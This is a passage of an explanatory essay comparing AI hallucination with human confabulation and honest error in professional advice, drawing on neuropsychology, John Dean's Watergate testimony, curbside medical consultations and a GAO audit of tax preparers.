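# Human confabulation and error in professional advice compared with AI hallucination

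## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison a good one?

Advisers such as lawyers, doctors and accountants sometimes tell clients false things in the belief that they are true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce false statements in fluent, confident prose. Engineers and journalists call these statements "hallucinations", and a common explanation is that chatbots, like people, misremember or fill a gap without noticing. Psychologists call this gap-filling in people "confabulation", and some researchers now use that word for language models too.

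In an invented example, a woman who fell on a ferry asks her lawyer how long she has to bring a claim. He tells her three years, but the correct answer is two.

He could honestly tell her "three years" for several reasons. He may not know that accidents at sea have a different deadline from ordinary ones. He may have read the right figure and misremembered it. She may have told him that she fell on some stairs but not that they were on a ferry, which determines the deadline. A senior colleague may have taught him the wrong rule. Or he may remember no figure and say "three years" because it sounds right, without noticing that he is guessing. He could also be lying, because he knows the deadline is two years and wants the claim to lapse.

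Now suppose she types her question into a chatbot and reads the same answer. If she files in the third year, she loses her claim whether a lawyer or the chatbot misinformed her, and she cannot tell from the words "three years" how the answer came about. The cause still matters because it determines what would have prevented the error. A better interview would have helped the lawyer who never heard about the ferry, but not the one who learned the wrong rule.

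### The terms

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants the listener to believe. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes, whatever the cause. A false memory is a recollection of something that never happened or happened differently; the lawyer who read "two" and remembers "three" has one. Confabulation is filling a gap in memory or knowledge with a false statement, without intending to deceive or realizing that the statement is made up. The lawyer who guesses without realizing it comes closest to this, but clinicians know confabulation mainly from patients with brain damage or dementia, so applying the word to a healthy professional stretches its meaning.

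In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. An AI hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Lies, honest errors and confabulations all depend on what a speaker believes or intends, whereas an AI hallucination depends only on the text. Anyone with a statute book can therefore establish that the chatbot's answer is a hallucination without settling whether anything in the program corresponds to belief.

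Researchers use the term "hallucination" more loosely than that. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for work from 2013 to 2023 and found 333 records that define it, with no agreed definition among them. In machine translation it can mean fluent output unrelated to the source, and in summarising it can mean content inconsistent with the document. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, illustrate a common division with a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumps over a creek. A translation that turns the boy into a girl is an "intrinsic" hallucination because it contradicts the source. A translation that calls the creek "large" is an "extrinsic" one because it adds a detail the source neither confirms nor rules out. The creek may in fact have been large, which is why definitions often cover unsupported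 statements as well as false ones. The ferry answer is a simpler case because it conflicts with the law.

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the program over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. In a later stage, called post-training, people or other programs rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model further to make the better-rated kind more likely. Many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the text that the model continues. After the words "You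 have", both "two years" and "three years" receive some probability. If the training text contains far more about ordinary injury claims than about ferries, the wrong answer, "three", may well get the higher probability, through the same steps that would produce it if it were right.

### The dispute over the word

"Hallucination" was at first a positive term in computing. Maleki and colleagues recount that around 2000, computer vision researchers used it for the useful technique of generating extra pixels to sharpen a blurred image. It later came to mean objects that an image program reported but that were not there, and then false text. Psychiatrists objected to the term. Østergaard and a colleague argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that a program without senses cannot hallucinate, and that the metaphor associates a machine's errors with an illness whose sufferers are already stigmatized.

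In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) make the best-known proposal for replacing the term "hallucination". They argue that saying a model hallucinates implies that it perceives, and that there is no evidence it does. Confabulation is a mistaken reconstruction shaped by existing knowledge, expectation and context, and it involves no perception. They find this a fair description of output that a program generates from learned patterns and the user's question. They concede that "confabulation" is less vivid and less widely known.

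Their case against "hallucination" is stronger than their case for "confabulation". They favour "confabulation" partly because it implies no consciousness, yet they define it as the production of a false memory without intent to deceive, and a false memory needs somebody to have it. They also suggest that the variability of a model's output probably accounts for its false details. Randomness can explain only some of them, because a model that always chooses the most likely token will still produce a falsehood wherever the most likely continuation is false. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is among the prominent supporters of the claim that people and models err alike, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is among its critics.

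Smith and colleagues anticipated the objection that their own term humanises the machine, and replied that a precise metaphor is better than a loose one. Maleki and colleagues point out that "confabulation" is also associated with mental illness, and prefer "fact fabrication". Others have proposed "bullshit", meaning talk without concern for truth, but *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports Gunkel and Coghlan's reply that this too describes the machine as if it were a person. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) recommends "false output", with separate names for the model's error, the user's habit of taking fluency for reliability, and the agreement that builds up between user and model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* and find that all the rival metaphors bring commitments of their own. They would still allow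 mental vocabulary as shorthand if the writer makes its scope explicit.

Some researchers have tried to do so by giving "confabulation" a technical sense. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a model confabulates when it gives the wrong output no matter what is changed at the time of answering, which the paper treats as a sign that the model lacks the relevant information. If the model has the information but still gets the answer wrong, the paper calls this a "semantic illusion", after people's tendency to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. The distinction would separate a lawyer who never learned the ferry rule from one who knows it and fails to apply it. The paper adds that the mechanisms in people and models are fundamentally different, so its use of "confabulation" is not evidence that the two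 are alike.

A more practical complaint, made by Tshilidzi Marwala in the United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025), is that the word "hallucination" excuses developers by presenting a predictable product fault as a charming quirk of the machine. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more people humanise AI systems, the easier it becomes for their makers to dodge responsibility. Brookings, a Washington research institute, has raised a similar worry about laws that describe tools as "making" decisions. Marwala cites no evidence that people who read the word blame companies less, and the most closely related experiments give the idea only modest support.

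Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, analysed answers from 122 students who read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. About half read a version that described the program as an agent that "tried" to help and "made an error"; the rest read one that described it as an instrument designed by a company. On a scale from 1 to 100, the students rated the company's responsibility at an average of 72 with the agent wording and 69 with the instrument wording, a small difference in the opposite direction from the complaint. The ratings bunched at a few values, however, which makes averages a poor guide. The agent wording did lower the company's responsibility in a regression that allowed for the students' experience with AI, but the effect appeared only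 there, so the evidence for it is weak.

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo varied how human the AI seemed. In one experiment, 163 participants blamed an AI with a name, an age and hobbies more than a nameless one, but did not blame the company significantly less. In another, 101 participants had to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility among the parties, and making the AI seem more human shifted some of the company's share to the AI. Because the total was fixed, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. The company still received more blame than the AI. Neither Joo nor Petersen and Almor tested the word "hallucination" itself.

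### How to test an analogy

The comparison would remain even if the word were changed, and philosophers have worked out how to examine comparisons. In an argument from analogy, two things are alike in known respects and one has a further feature, so we conclude that the other plausibly has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes Mary Hesse's 1966 account, which arranges such arguments in a table with a column for each thing being compared. Some features match (the positive analogy), some differ (the negative analogy), and for others nobody yet knows whether they match (the neutral analogy). These usual names go back to John Maynard Keynes. Whatever one hopes to infer belongs to the neutral analogy.

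For the ferry example the table might begin like this.

| | Lawyer who guesses without noticing | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Says "three years" with no sign of doubt | Produces "three years" with no sign of doubt |
| Shared | The figure is right for a more common kind of claim | The same |
| Different | Learned the law from study, colleagues and cases | Acquired its patterns by numerical adjustment to text |
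| Different | A person with a professional licence to lose | A product that a company supplies |
| To be found out | Would often feel unsure if he stopped to think | Does anything inside the program mark the answer as a guess? |

Counting the rows does not show whether an analogy is good. The Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments, but nobody would infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do. Hesse therefore set three conditions. The two things must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the second thing must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. In her view, the old analogy between heat and a flowing fluid failed the last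 condition once physicists found that heat is not conserved. Critics think her conditions are too strict, and the Encyclopedia adds that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion being drawn.

People use the similarity between advisers and chatbots to explain, predict and excuse errors.

The comparison must meet the highest standard when it is used as an explanation, because it then claims that human and AI errors share a cause. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as one system of relations that holds across different elements, whether or not those elements are alike, so the difference between neurons and numbers does not by itself undermine the comparison. But the same relations must hold in both cases, and a similar result is weak evidence that they do. Berberette and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model, to describe animals that feed on dead matter and then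 to cite a source. The model named and summarised an article that does not exist. They call this "source amnesia", after the human failure to recall where one learned something. A person with source amnesia did have a source and has lost track of it. Training, however, adjusts numbers that all the texts share and keeps no record of what each page contributed, so the model may never have had a source to forget.

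A comparison can suggest predictions even when no shared cause is known. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no cause that tied them to a thirteenth property of electricity, attraction to pointed metal, but he proposed an experiment to see whether lightning had it too. Similarly, someone who knows that leading questions distort human recollection can guess that a false premise in a question will draw false answers from a chatbot, and then test the guess. Smith and colleagues made a bolder prediction. They likened current models to the brain's left hemisphere working without the right, and forecast systems in which several specialised models interact. That forecast could come true without supporting the comparison with the brain, because engineers have their own reasons for dividing work among programs.

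The excuse is the familiar remark that people make mistakes too. For it to work, the two kinds of error must share whatever makes an error forgivable, which may have little to do with similar mechanisms. British courts have had to decide which similarities matter in a comparable way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a maker of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a snail in the bottle, because the maker owed her reasonable care and she had no chance to inspect the contents. Judges later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift, but not to a case where a defective crane injured a workman who had been able to examine it and knew of its faults. A lift is more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, but the cases were decided on whether the injured person could have checked. Honesty does little to excuse the ferry client's lawyer, because he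 can believe everything he says and still have been careless in not looking up the deadline.

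## How do honest people come to say false things with confidence?

Researchers have studied honest false statements most closely in people with brain damage. Moscovitch's *Confabulation* includes an interview with HW, a 61-year-old man whose frontal lobes had lost part of their blood supply after an operation on a bleeding artery. HW said that he had married four months earlier and had four children, aged from 22 to 32. The ages were nearly right. When the interviewer asked how he had come to have four children in four months, he laughed and said that they were adopted. The interviewer told him that his records showed a marriage of over thirty years. HW found this very strange but still believed that he had married four months earlier. When questioned further, he said that he had divorced his first wife and, being Catholic, explained that the first marriage had been invalid.

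Moscovitch calls confabulation "honest lying". He separates "primary" confabulations from the "secondary" ones with which a patient explains away the resulting contradictions. The patient HW's claim that he had been married for four months was a primary confabulation. It left him needing to explain how he had children, and he did so with a secondary one, that they were adopted.

The physician Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in the late nineteenth century in malnourished alcoholics with severe memory loss, an illness now named after him. Doctors today also see it after head injuries, brain inflammation and, above all, a burst aneurysm (a weak, bulging stretch of artery) in the anterior communicating artery, which supplies the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who kept walking out of her therapy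 sessions because she believed she worked at the clinic and had patients to see. Another patient, a young lawyer, searched desperately for her files, convinced that the court was expecting her. Others can easily mistake such behaviour for malice. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* describes a 73-year-old former businessman whose stories, after an aneurysm of this kind, led nursing home staff to call him "a liar and a troublemaker".

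Most confabulations are less conspicuous. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that bizarre or implausible ones made up less than 5 per cent of the total in their group's research. Usually the patient reports a habit as if it were a particular event, saying, for example, that he went to work yesterday when he spent the day in hospital. One patient waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had only come with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed he needed a scan too. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Only someone who knows the patient's life can tell that such a story is false, just as the ferry client would need to know the law to tell that "three years" was wrong.

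Clinicians commonly divide confabulations into provoked ones, which a question or memory test draws out, and spontaneous ones, which the patient produces unprompted. They have long disagreed about whether these are two disorders or two degrees of one. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, examined 16 patients with severe amnesia. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words each patient added when recalling a list. Healthy people add about one over the whole test. They classed as spontaneous confabulators only the six patients who had at some point acted on a confabulation.

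The two measures did not go together. One woman added no wrong words, but one morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because her little boy needed feeding, although her children were adults. Another woman added 37 wrong words, yet she never confabulated in conversation and soon managed her daily life independently. This suggests that spontaneous confabulation is not simply the severe form of the provoked kind, since we would then expect the first woman to have done badly on the list.

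Sixteen patients is a small sample, and a case in *Confabulation and frontal lobe dysfunction* (Kapur and Coughlan, 1980) better fits the idea of a single scale. The patient at first produced both "fantastic" and ordinary "momentary" confabulations. Several months later he produced only momentary ones, and his results on tests of frontal lobe function had improved. *Forms of confabulation* (2012), which compared four forms in 29 amnesic patients, still describes the question of distinct forms as a matter of debate.

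### Why patients confabulate

The most familiar explanation is that patients invent answers to fill gaps in their memory, perhaps out of embarrassment. Schnider and colleagues tested this by asking patients 30 questions. Half were about real people, places and words ("Where is Los Angeles?"), and half were about things that do not exist, such as Princess Lolita, a place called Premont and an object called a "water-cove". Nobody can have forgotten who Princess Lolita is, so a patient who explains who she is must be filling a gap. The confabulating patients showed no special tendency to answer the fake questions.

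Embarrassment does not account for HW either. Moscovitch grants that HW's wish to make sense of his own story may explain the adopted children, but it cannot explain why he first said "four months". Schnider accepts that gap-filling lies behind some confabulations in conversation, though he found no link with the kind that patients act on. It is therefore safest to read "filling a gap" in a definition of confabulation as a description of the result, in which something false stands where a true memory should be. The patient need not have noticed a gap or wanted to hide it.

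Another explanation is a failure of source monitoring, the ability to keep track of where a memory or belief came from. A patient who cannot do this may mistake something he has read, imagined or discussed for something that happened to him. HW once mistook Moscovitch for an insurance salesman after the two had talked about a friend of his who was one. Schnider objects that tests of source monitoring require conscious effort and have failed to separate amnesic patients who confabulate from those who do not. Part of his evidence for this is unpublished.

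Other researchers attribute confabulation to a disturbed sense of time, which leads patients to combine true memories from different years. Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that confabulating patients mistake what happened often for what happened once. In an experiment from their group, people studied some items once and others four times. The confabulating patients mistook repeated items for ones they had seen only once, while amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not. Moscovitch thinks this confusion about time is a symptom of a deeper problem, because it cannot explain pure inventions or false statements about history and geography.

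Moscovitch himself proposes that confabulation results from a failure of what he calls strategic retrieval. Sometimes a cue brings a memory to mind automatically. At other times a person has to work out where the answer might lie, search for it, and then check whether the result fits the question and everything else they know. Moscovitch argues that people confabulate when the search produces a wrong answer and the check fails to reject it. His theory also explains why the patients' most common error is to give no answer or a very thin one, since a damaged search often finds nothing.

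Schnider places the failure before any deliberate checking could begin. His main evidence comes from a picture test. A person looks at a long series of pictures and says which ones have already appeared. In the first run, familiarity is enough to give the right answer. The tester then shows the same pictures in a second run and asks only about repetitions within that run. Every picture now looks familiar, so the person has to sense which ones have already appeared in this run. Healthy people found this easy, and amnesic patients who did not confabulate did no worse in the second run than in the first. Patients who acted on their confabulations gave many more false positives in the second run, even after a break of half an hour or more. As individual patients recovered this ability, they also stopped confabulating.

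Recordings of electrical activity in healthy brains showed a distinctive response to the misleading pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds, whereas the activity connected with recognising and storing a picture came at around 400 to 600. Schnider concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, screens out thoughts that do not belong to the present before a person is aware of their content, a process he calls "reality filtering". When the filter fails, an old memory of going to court feels just like a plan for today. If he is right, the lawyer looking for her files was not ignoring doubts, because the process that would have raised them had already failed.

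Schnider limits the theory to patients who act on their confabulations, and notes that only a minority of people with the typical damage develop the condition. The picture test may also predict poorly when researchers select patients by a single disease instead of by the severity of their amnesia. Dalla Barba and La Corte disagree with him about the anatomy. They count more than 20 brain regions where damage has led to confabulation, and argue that the hippocampus, a structure essential for new memories, must be at least partly intact for confabulation to occur. Schnider replies that extensive hippocampal damage does not protect against confabulation.

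Accounts also differ on how confident the patients are. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients who feel strongly that they are right and greatly resist the truth. Moscovitch found that some patients cling to a story while others drop it as soon as the examiner objects, and that they become truly stubborn only when they are trying to act on the story.

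### John Dean's testimony

Healthy people also report things that never happened, although researchers seldom have an exact record to check them against. The Watergate affair provided one. In June 1972 police caught burglars in the Democratic Party's Washington offices, where they had planned to tap the telephones for President Nixon's re-election campaign. John Dean, Nixon's counsel, helped conceal the White House's involvement. A year later he described the cover-up under oath to a Senate committee, in a 245-page statement covering dozens of meetings, and some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then discovered that Nixon had secretly been recording every conversation in the Oval Office.

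In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser tested Dean's memory by comparing his account of two meetings with the published transcripts. Dean had told the senators that he could not repeat exact words but could recall "the gist of a conversation".

John Dean's testimony about his meeting with Nixon on September 15, 1972, was often wrong even about the substance of what was said. A grand jury had just charged the five Watergate burglars and two organisers, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, but nobody more senior. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that his chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him informed of Dean's work, praised that work, and was pleased that the case had stopped with Liddy. Dean said he replied that he could not take all the credit and that the matter might one day unravel. The transcript of the opening contains none of this. Later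 in the meeting, Dean predicted the opposite, that nothing would "come crashing down". Nixon did eventually praise him, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not remember the phrase. Dean remembered some talk about the bugging of Nixon's 1968 campaign, but he attributed to Nixon a reference to the former FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Dean himself had made.

Neisser does not think Dean was lying. Nixon had plainly known about the cover-up, so the real conversation was as damaging to him as the invented one, and Dean had nothing to gain by changing it. Some errors may have come from Dean's general knowledge of how meetings go. People usually ask a visitor to sit down, and Nixon may have done so with a wave of the hand. Neisser believes the other errors came from Dean remembering the meeting as it should have been, with the President praising him at once and Dean giving the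 warning that later events proved right.

Senator Baker's cross-examination showed that Dean was less sure of these memories than his prepared statement had made him sound. When Baker asked whether Nixon had said that no one in the White House had been indicted, Dean talked around the question, then admitted that he could not recall. He also conceded that he had only inferred Nixon's pleasure about Liddy. When Baker kept asking for the President's words, Dean testified that Nixon had said he appreciated how difficult the job had been, and that this was "close to the exact language". A few minutes later Dean insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that does not occur in the transcript. The questioning exposed how poorly Dean remembered exact words, but Neisser suspects that it made him more believable overall, because he came across as a man with a sound memory for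 gist who also remembered the occasional phrase.

Dean's testimony was much more accurate about the meeting of March 21, 1973. He had asked for the meeting to lay out the whole affair, and he spent about an hour delivering a report he had prepared. His testimony gave the gist of that hour accurately. He also came close to quoting his own warning about a "cancer" on the presidency, an image he had borrowed from a colleague the day before and used more than once in the meeting. But he embellished the warning by adding that the cancer would kill the President if nobody removed it. Haldeman then joined them for another 45 minutes, and Dean remembered almost nothing of that part.

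During the same meeting, Nixon said several times that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars, who were demanding money for their silence. Dean remembered this but dated it to March 13, eight days earlier. He told the senators that he could "very vividly recall" how Nixon rolled back his chair, leaned towards Haldeman and said that a million dollars was no problem. The transcript for March 13 contains no such remark. Dean also moved one of his own jokes to that date. Neisser argues that Dean thought of March 21 as the day of his great report, so he assigned anything else he remembered from it to other days.

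Neisser still considers the testimony true at a deeper level. Nixon knew about the cover-up, wanted it to succeed and was willing to pay for it, and the courts later sent his most senior aides to prison for what Dean had said they did. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like the one about the million dollars, which seem to record a single episode but combine what many similar episodes had in common. Dean had repeatedly heard Nixon express the same attitudes, and he put them into scenes that had not happened, or had happened differently.

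The defence works for Dean's account of what kind of president Nixon was, but it is weaker for his account of what Nixon said on a particular day, which is what the senators had asked about. Dean's accurate recall of March 21 also depended on rehearsal, which his memory of the September 15 compliments lacked. A memory that keeps what many occasions have in common is reliable in typical cases but not in exceptional ones. The ferry lawyer may correctly remember the deadline his injured clients usually face and still be wrong about the ferry case.

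Neisser guessed that Dean's ambition and the importance of the hearings had led him to reconstruct his memories more than most people would.

### What people remember of a conversation

Laboratory studies partly support that guess. Psychologists record a conversation, later ask the speakers to recall all of it, and count the separate ideas they reproduce. Speakers usually recall between 0 and 20 per cent. Stafford and Daly (1984) tested 128 people five minutes after a seven-minute chat. On average, participants recalled the gist of 10 per cent of it, while the best recalled 40 per cent and the worst recalled nothing. In a study by Ross and Sicoly (1979), people tested after three or four days recalled 6 per cent of what they had said and 3 per cent of what the other person had said.

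These figures measure how much people forget, not how much they make up. People who recall freely tend to leave out whatever they are unsure of, so the little they report is often right, and it does not necessarily become less accurate over time. Miller and colleagues (1996) put the share of errors at 7 per cent. But in Ross and Sicoly's study, only 56 per cent of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. The most common mistakes were things they had read before the conversation and conclusions they had drawn that nobody had said aloud. Dean made the second kind of mistake when he reported his impression that Nixon was pleased as something close to a quotation.

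How a witness is questioned affects how much he forgets and how much he invents. Precise questions draw out more detail than an open request does, but more of it is wrong. Baker wanted exact words, and a witness who keeps answering "I can't recall" risks losing the committee's trust in everything else he has said. In free recall, a witness can stay silent about what he doesn't remember, and Baker's questions took away that protection.

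People also tend to forget who told them something before they forget the thing itself. They then infer the source from what seems likely, so they are more inclined to attribute a statement about the law to a lawyer than to a doctor. A client may therefore honestly credit her solicitor with a rule she heard from a neighbour. The solicitor, who remembers his own words better than hers, may also be honest when he denies that she mentioned a ferry.

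For courts, this makes notes taken at the time more valuable than later recollection, though notes have gaps too. Lamb and colleagues (2000) compared experienced child-abuse investigators' supposedly verbatim notes with audio recordings. The investigators added almost nothing false, but they left out a quarter of the relevant details the children gave and 57 per cent of their own remarks. This makes it hard for a reader to tell what a child volunteered from what came only after a prompt.

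### Leading questions and invented reasons

Schacter's *The Seven Sins of Memory* describes seven kinds of ordinary memory failure, and three of them produce false content. Misattribution assigns a memory to the wrong source, as Dean did with the remark about Hoover. Bias reshapes the past to fit what a person now knows or believes, which would cover the warning Dean wished he had given. Suggestibility lets leading questions or comments implant a memory. Schacter argues that all seven are by-products of features that otherwise make memory useful, not defects in its design.

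In a classic 1974 demonstration of suggestibility, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students who read that the cars had "smashed" into each other gave higher estimates than students who read that they had "hit" each other. Speed is hard to judge, so the verb might only have influenced a guess. But a week later, those who had read "smashed" were also more likely to report broken glass, though the film had shown none. The researchers chose their wording on purpose, but a client's innocent question can also contain a false assumption.

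Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour, and that when asked for a reason they give one that sounds plausible. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of a row of identical stockings. They strongly favoured those on the right, but they explained their choice by talking about the stockings themselves, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

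In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people did not notice the swap. They explained why they had picked that face, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Those features cannot have been the reason for the original choice. This resembles HW's claim that his children were adopted more than it resembles Dean's testimony, because both HW and these participants accepted a false premise and sincerely made up an explanation to fit it. However, the stakes were low and an experimenter had arranged the deception, so we cannot infer from the result how often people defend important decisions this way.

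In a 2015 study, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance, and then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of them invented. People who considered themselves knowledgeable were more likely to claim familiarity with the invented terms, even when warned that the list contained some. In another experiment, some participants first took an easy geography quiz that made them feel well informed, and they then claimed to know more nonexistent places than the others did. Feeling knowledgeable therefore seems to have helped cause the false claims.

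The method resembles that of the Princess Lolita questions, but confabulating patients were not especially likely to fall for fake items, whereas people who thought themselves experts were. The comparison is loose, because ticking a box for "familiar" commits a person to less than explaining who the princess is. It does suggest that people can claim false knowledge without any fault of memory, by inferring from "I know this subject" that they must know this part of it.

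### Where confabulation begins

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as confabulation. Moscovitch sees the patients as an exaggerated example of what happens in everyone, because normal remembering also pieces a scene together from fragments and can get the context wrong. Healthy people also add false details when they retell a story long after hearing it, and on one view provoked confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory. Dalla Barba and La Corte likewise accept that healthy people occasionally confabulate. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, by contrast, associates confabulation mostly with patients, while allowing that false recall can happen to anyone. According to *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease*, researchers have not agreed on the causes, classification or even definition of confabulation.

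Schnider's work helps place at least part of the boundary between ordinary memory errors and confabulation. Healthy people also produce wrong words in memory tests, only fewer than patients do, so a sharp division there would be arbitrary. But ordinary forgetfulness has no counterpart to a hospital patient acting for weeks, against all the evidence, on the belief that they are due in court, and Schnider attributes this behavior to a separate cause.

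HW and Dean illustrate the difference. HW agreed that his story sounded strange but went on believing it. When Baker first pressed him, Dean compared what he had said with what he could remember and withdrew part of it. He could still check his memory, though he stopped doing so when the pressure grew. By that standard, Dean's errors were ordinary reconstruction, even though he got little of the September meeting right.

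Confabulating patients are wrong mostly about their own lives. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a man who confabulated most about personal episodes and did not confabulate at a raised rate on general knowledge questions. Dalla Barba and La Corte find the same pattern more widely. Their patients may believe they are still at school but can usually name the president. Moscovitch, however, also observed false statements about history and geography.

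Professional advice, however, is largely general knowledge applied to someone else's case. The lawyer who says "three years" is more like the people who recognised nonexistent financial terms than like the woman who packed her suitcase, because he is neither disoriented nor misremembering his own past.

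## Why do professionals give clients false advice?

A lawyer who knows every deadline will still give the ferry client the wrong deadline if the client doesn't mention the ferry. Medicine offers the best measurements of this kind of error, because doctors often advise one another about patients whom only one of them has seen. In American hospitals, a "curbside" consultation is one in which a specialist answers a colleague's question without seeing the patient. *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice* (Gwiazdon and Stead, 2026) calls the practice "ubiquitous" and notes that doctors have no agreed way of doing it well and mostly learn it by watching others.

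*Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (Burden et al., 2013) compared this informal advice with advice given after a proper examination. The study took place at Denver Health, a 500-bed public hospital, and involved 18 hospitalists, who are doctors specialising in treating hospital patients. When a colleague asked one of them for an informal opinion, the hospitalist could ask the usual questions but not open the patient's record. A second hospitalist, who knew only the patient's identity and the question, then examined the patient, read the record and gave separate advice within a few hours. Afterwards the two compared notes. Over 215 days the hospitalists received 50 requests, and 47 of the patients had both kinds of consultation.

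In 24 of the 47 cases (51 per cent), the first hospitalist had received wrong or incomplete information. The second hospitalist gave different advice in 19 of those 24 cases, and in 7 of the 23 where the information was sound. Those seven cases show roughly how often two doctors disagree even when both have the right facts, so bad information cannot explain every difference among the 19. It does seem to explain the most serious ones, since the full consultation led to a major change of treatment for ten patients, and the first hospitalist had received flawed information about all ten. One doctor had asked only when to repeat a chest X-ray for a patient with low blood oxygen. The patient had sepsis involving a drug-resistant organism, and the second hospitalist changed the antibiotics.

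The hospitalists could not reliably tell that something was missing. Information was as likely to be flawed when they asked many questions as when they asked few, and senior doctors supplied flawed information about as often as juniors did. The paper also reports no link between flawed information and the hospitalist's own sense that a case needed a full consultation. But its table shows that the information was flawed in 16 of the 18 informal consultations that the doctors judged inadequate. They may have made that judgment only after comparing notes.

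This was a small study in one hospital, and the two doctors who had given the advice also judged whether it differed. An independent reviewer agreed with them on 24 of the 28 cases in which they thought the second consultation had changed the patient's care. The study also treats the second opinion as correct, which it usually was, but not necessarily in every case. On the other hand, the people describing the patients were mostly doctors, who have a much better idea than a lay client of which facts matter.

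Clients also leave things out on purpose. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked 4,510 American adults in two online surveys whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. In the younger sample, whose average age was 36, 81 per cent had, compared with 61 per cent in the sample limited to people aged 50 and over. Between 10 and 16 per cent had deliberately not mentioned a medicine they were taking, which could lead a doctor to prescribe another that is dangerous in combination with it. The most common reason for withholding information was not wanting to be lectured or judged. But for about a third of their omissions, respondents said they hadn't thought the information mattered, like the ferry client.

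Patients most often concealed that they disagreed with a recommendation or that they did not understand their instructions. Concealing either keeps the clinician from learning that the advice has gone wrong when it would be easiest to correct, although it does not give the clinician a false picture of the illness.

These percentages cover a whole lifetime of appointments, so they do not measure how often a patient withholds something on a given visit. Levy and colleagues also did not trace any omission to false advice. The respondents were members of paid online panels, not a random sample of patients.

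### The wrong rule

In early 2014, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as taxpayers at 19 randomly chosen branches of commercial tax preparation chains. McTigue (2014) described the results to a Senate committee in *Paid Tax Return Preparers*. In ten visits, the investigator played a waitress with unreported cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her. In the other nine, the investigator played a mechanic who, like his wife, had some side income. The office had worked out the correct refunds beforehand with expert help.

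Two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund. Four more came within $52 of it, and the other 13 overstated it by at least $100, three of them by $3,718.

Missing information does not explain most of this false advice. After the waitress mentioned her tips, one preparer wrongly told her that she did not have to report any that were not listed on her employer's wage statement. Another wrongly said that the mechanic could leave out investment income if he had reinvested it. A third correctly asked how much time the waitress's older child spent with her, and learned that it was only weekends. After consulting the office manager, that preparer still told the waitress, incorrectly, that she could claim a tax credit for the child as long as nobody else did.

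Some preparers got the result right but gave the client a false reason for it. All 19 correctly left out a credit for child care, but many said this was because the client lacked the carer's Social Security number. A parent who has tried and failed to get the number can still claim the credit. The waitress was ineligible because she had not tried, and the mechanic because he and his wife had used the child care to run errands, not to work. The false explanation did not make their returns wrong, but it could cost them money in another year if they relied on it.

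Some of the errors were dishonest. Two preparers showed the mechanic his refund with and without the side income, then left the income out, so they evidently knew that it made a difference. Twelve of the 19 omitted income of this sort. We can't tell from the visits how many of the other ten believed they were correct, since a larger refund pleases the customer either way. Mistakes that cost the client money are better evidence of honest error, because preparers had no apparent reason to make them on purpose. Five preparers chose a smaller sales tax deduction than the tax authority's free online calculator would have given them, and one took a standard deduction about $3,000 below what the mechanic could have claimed by listing his expenses.

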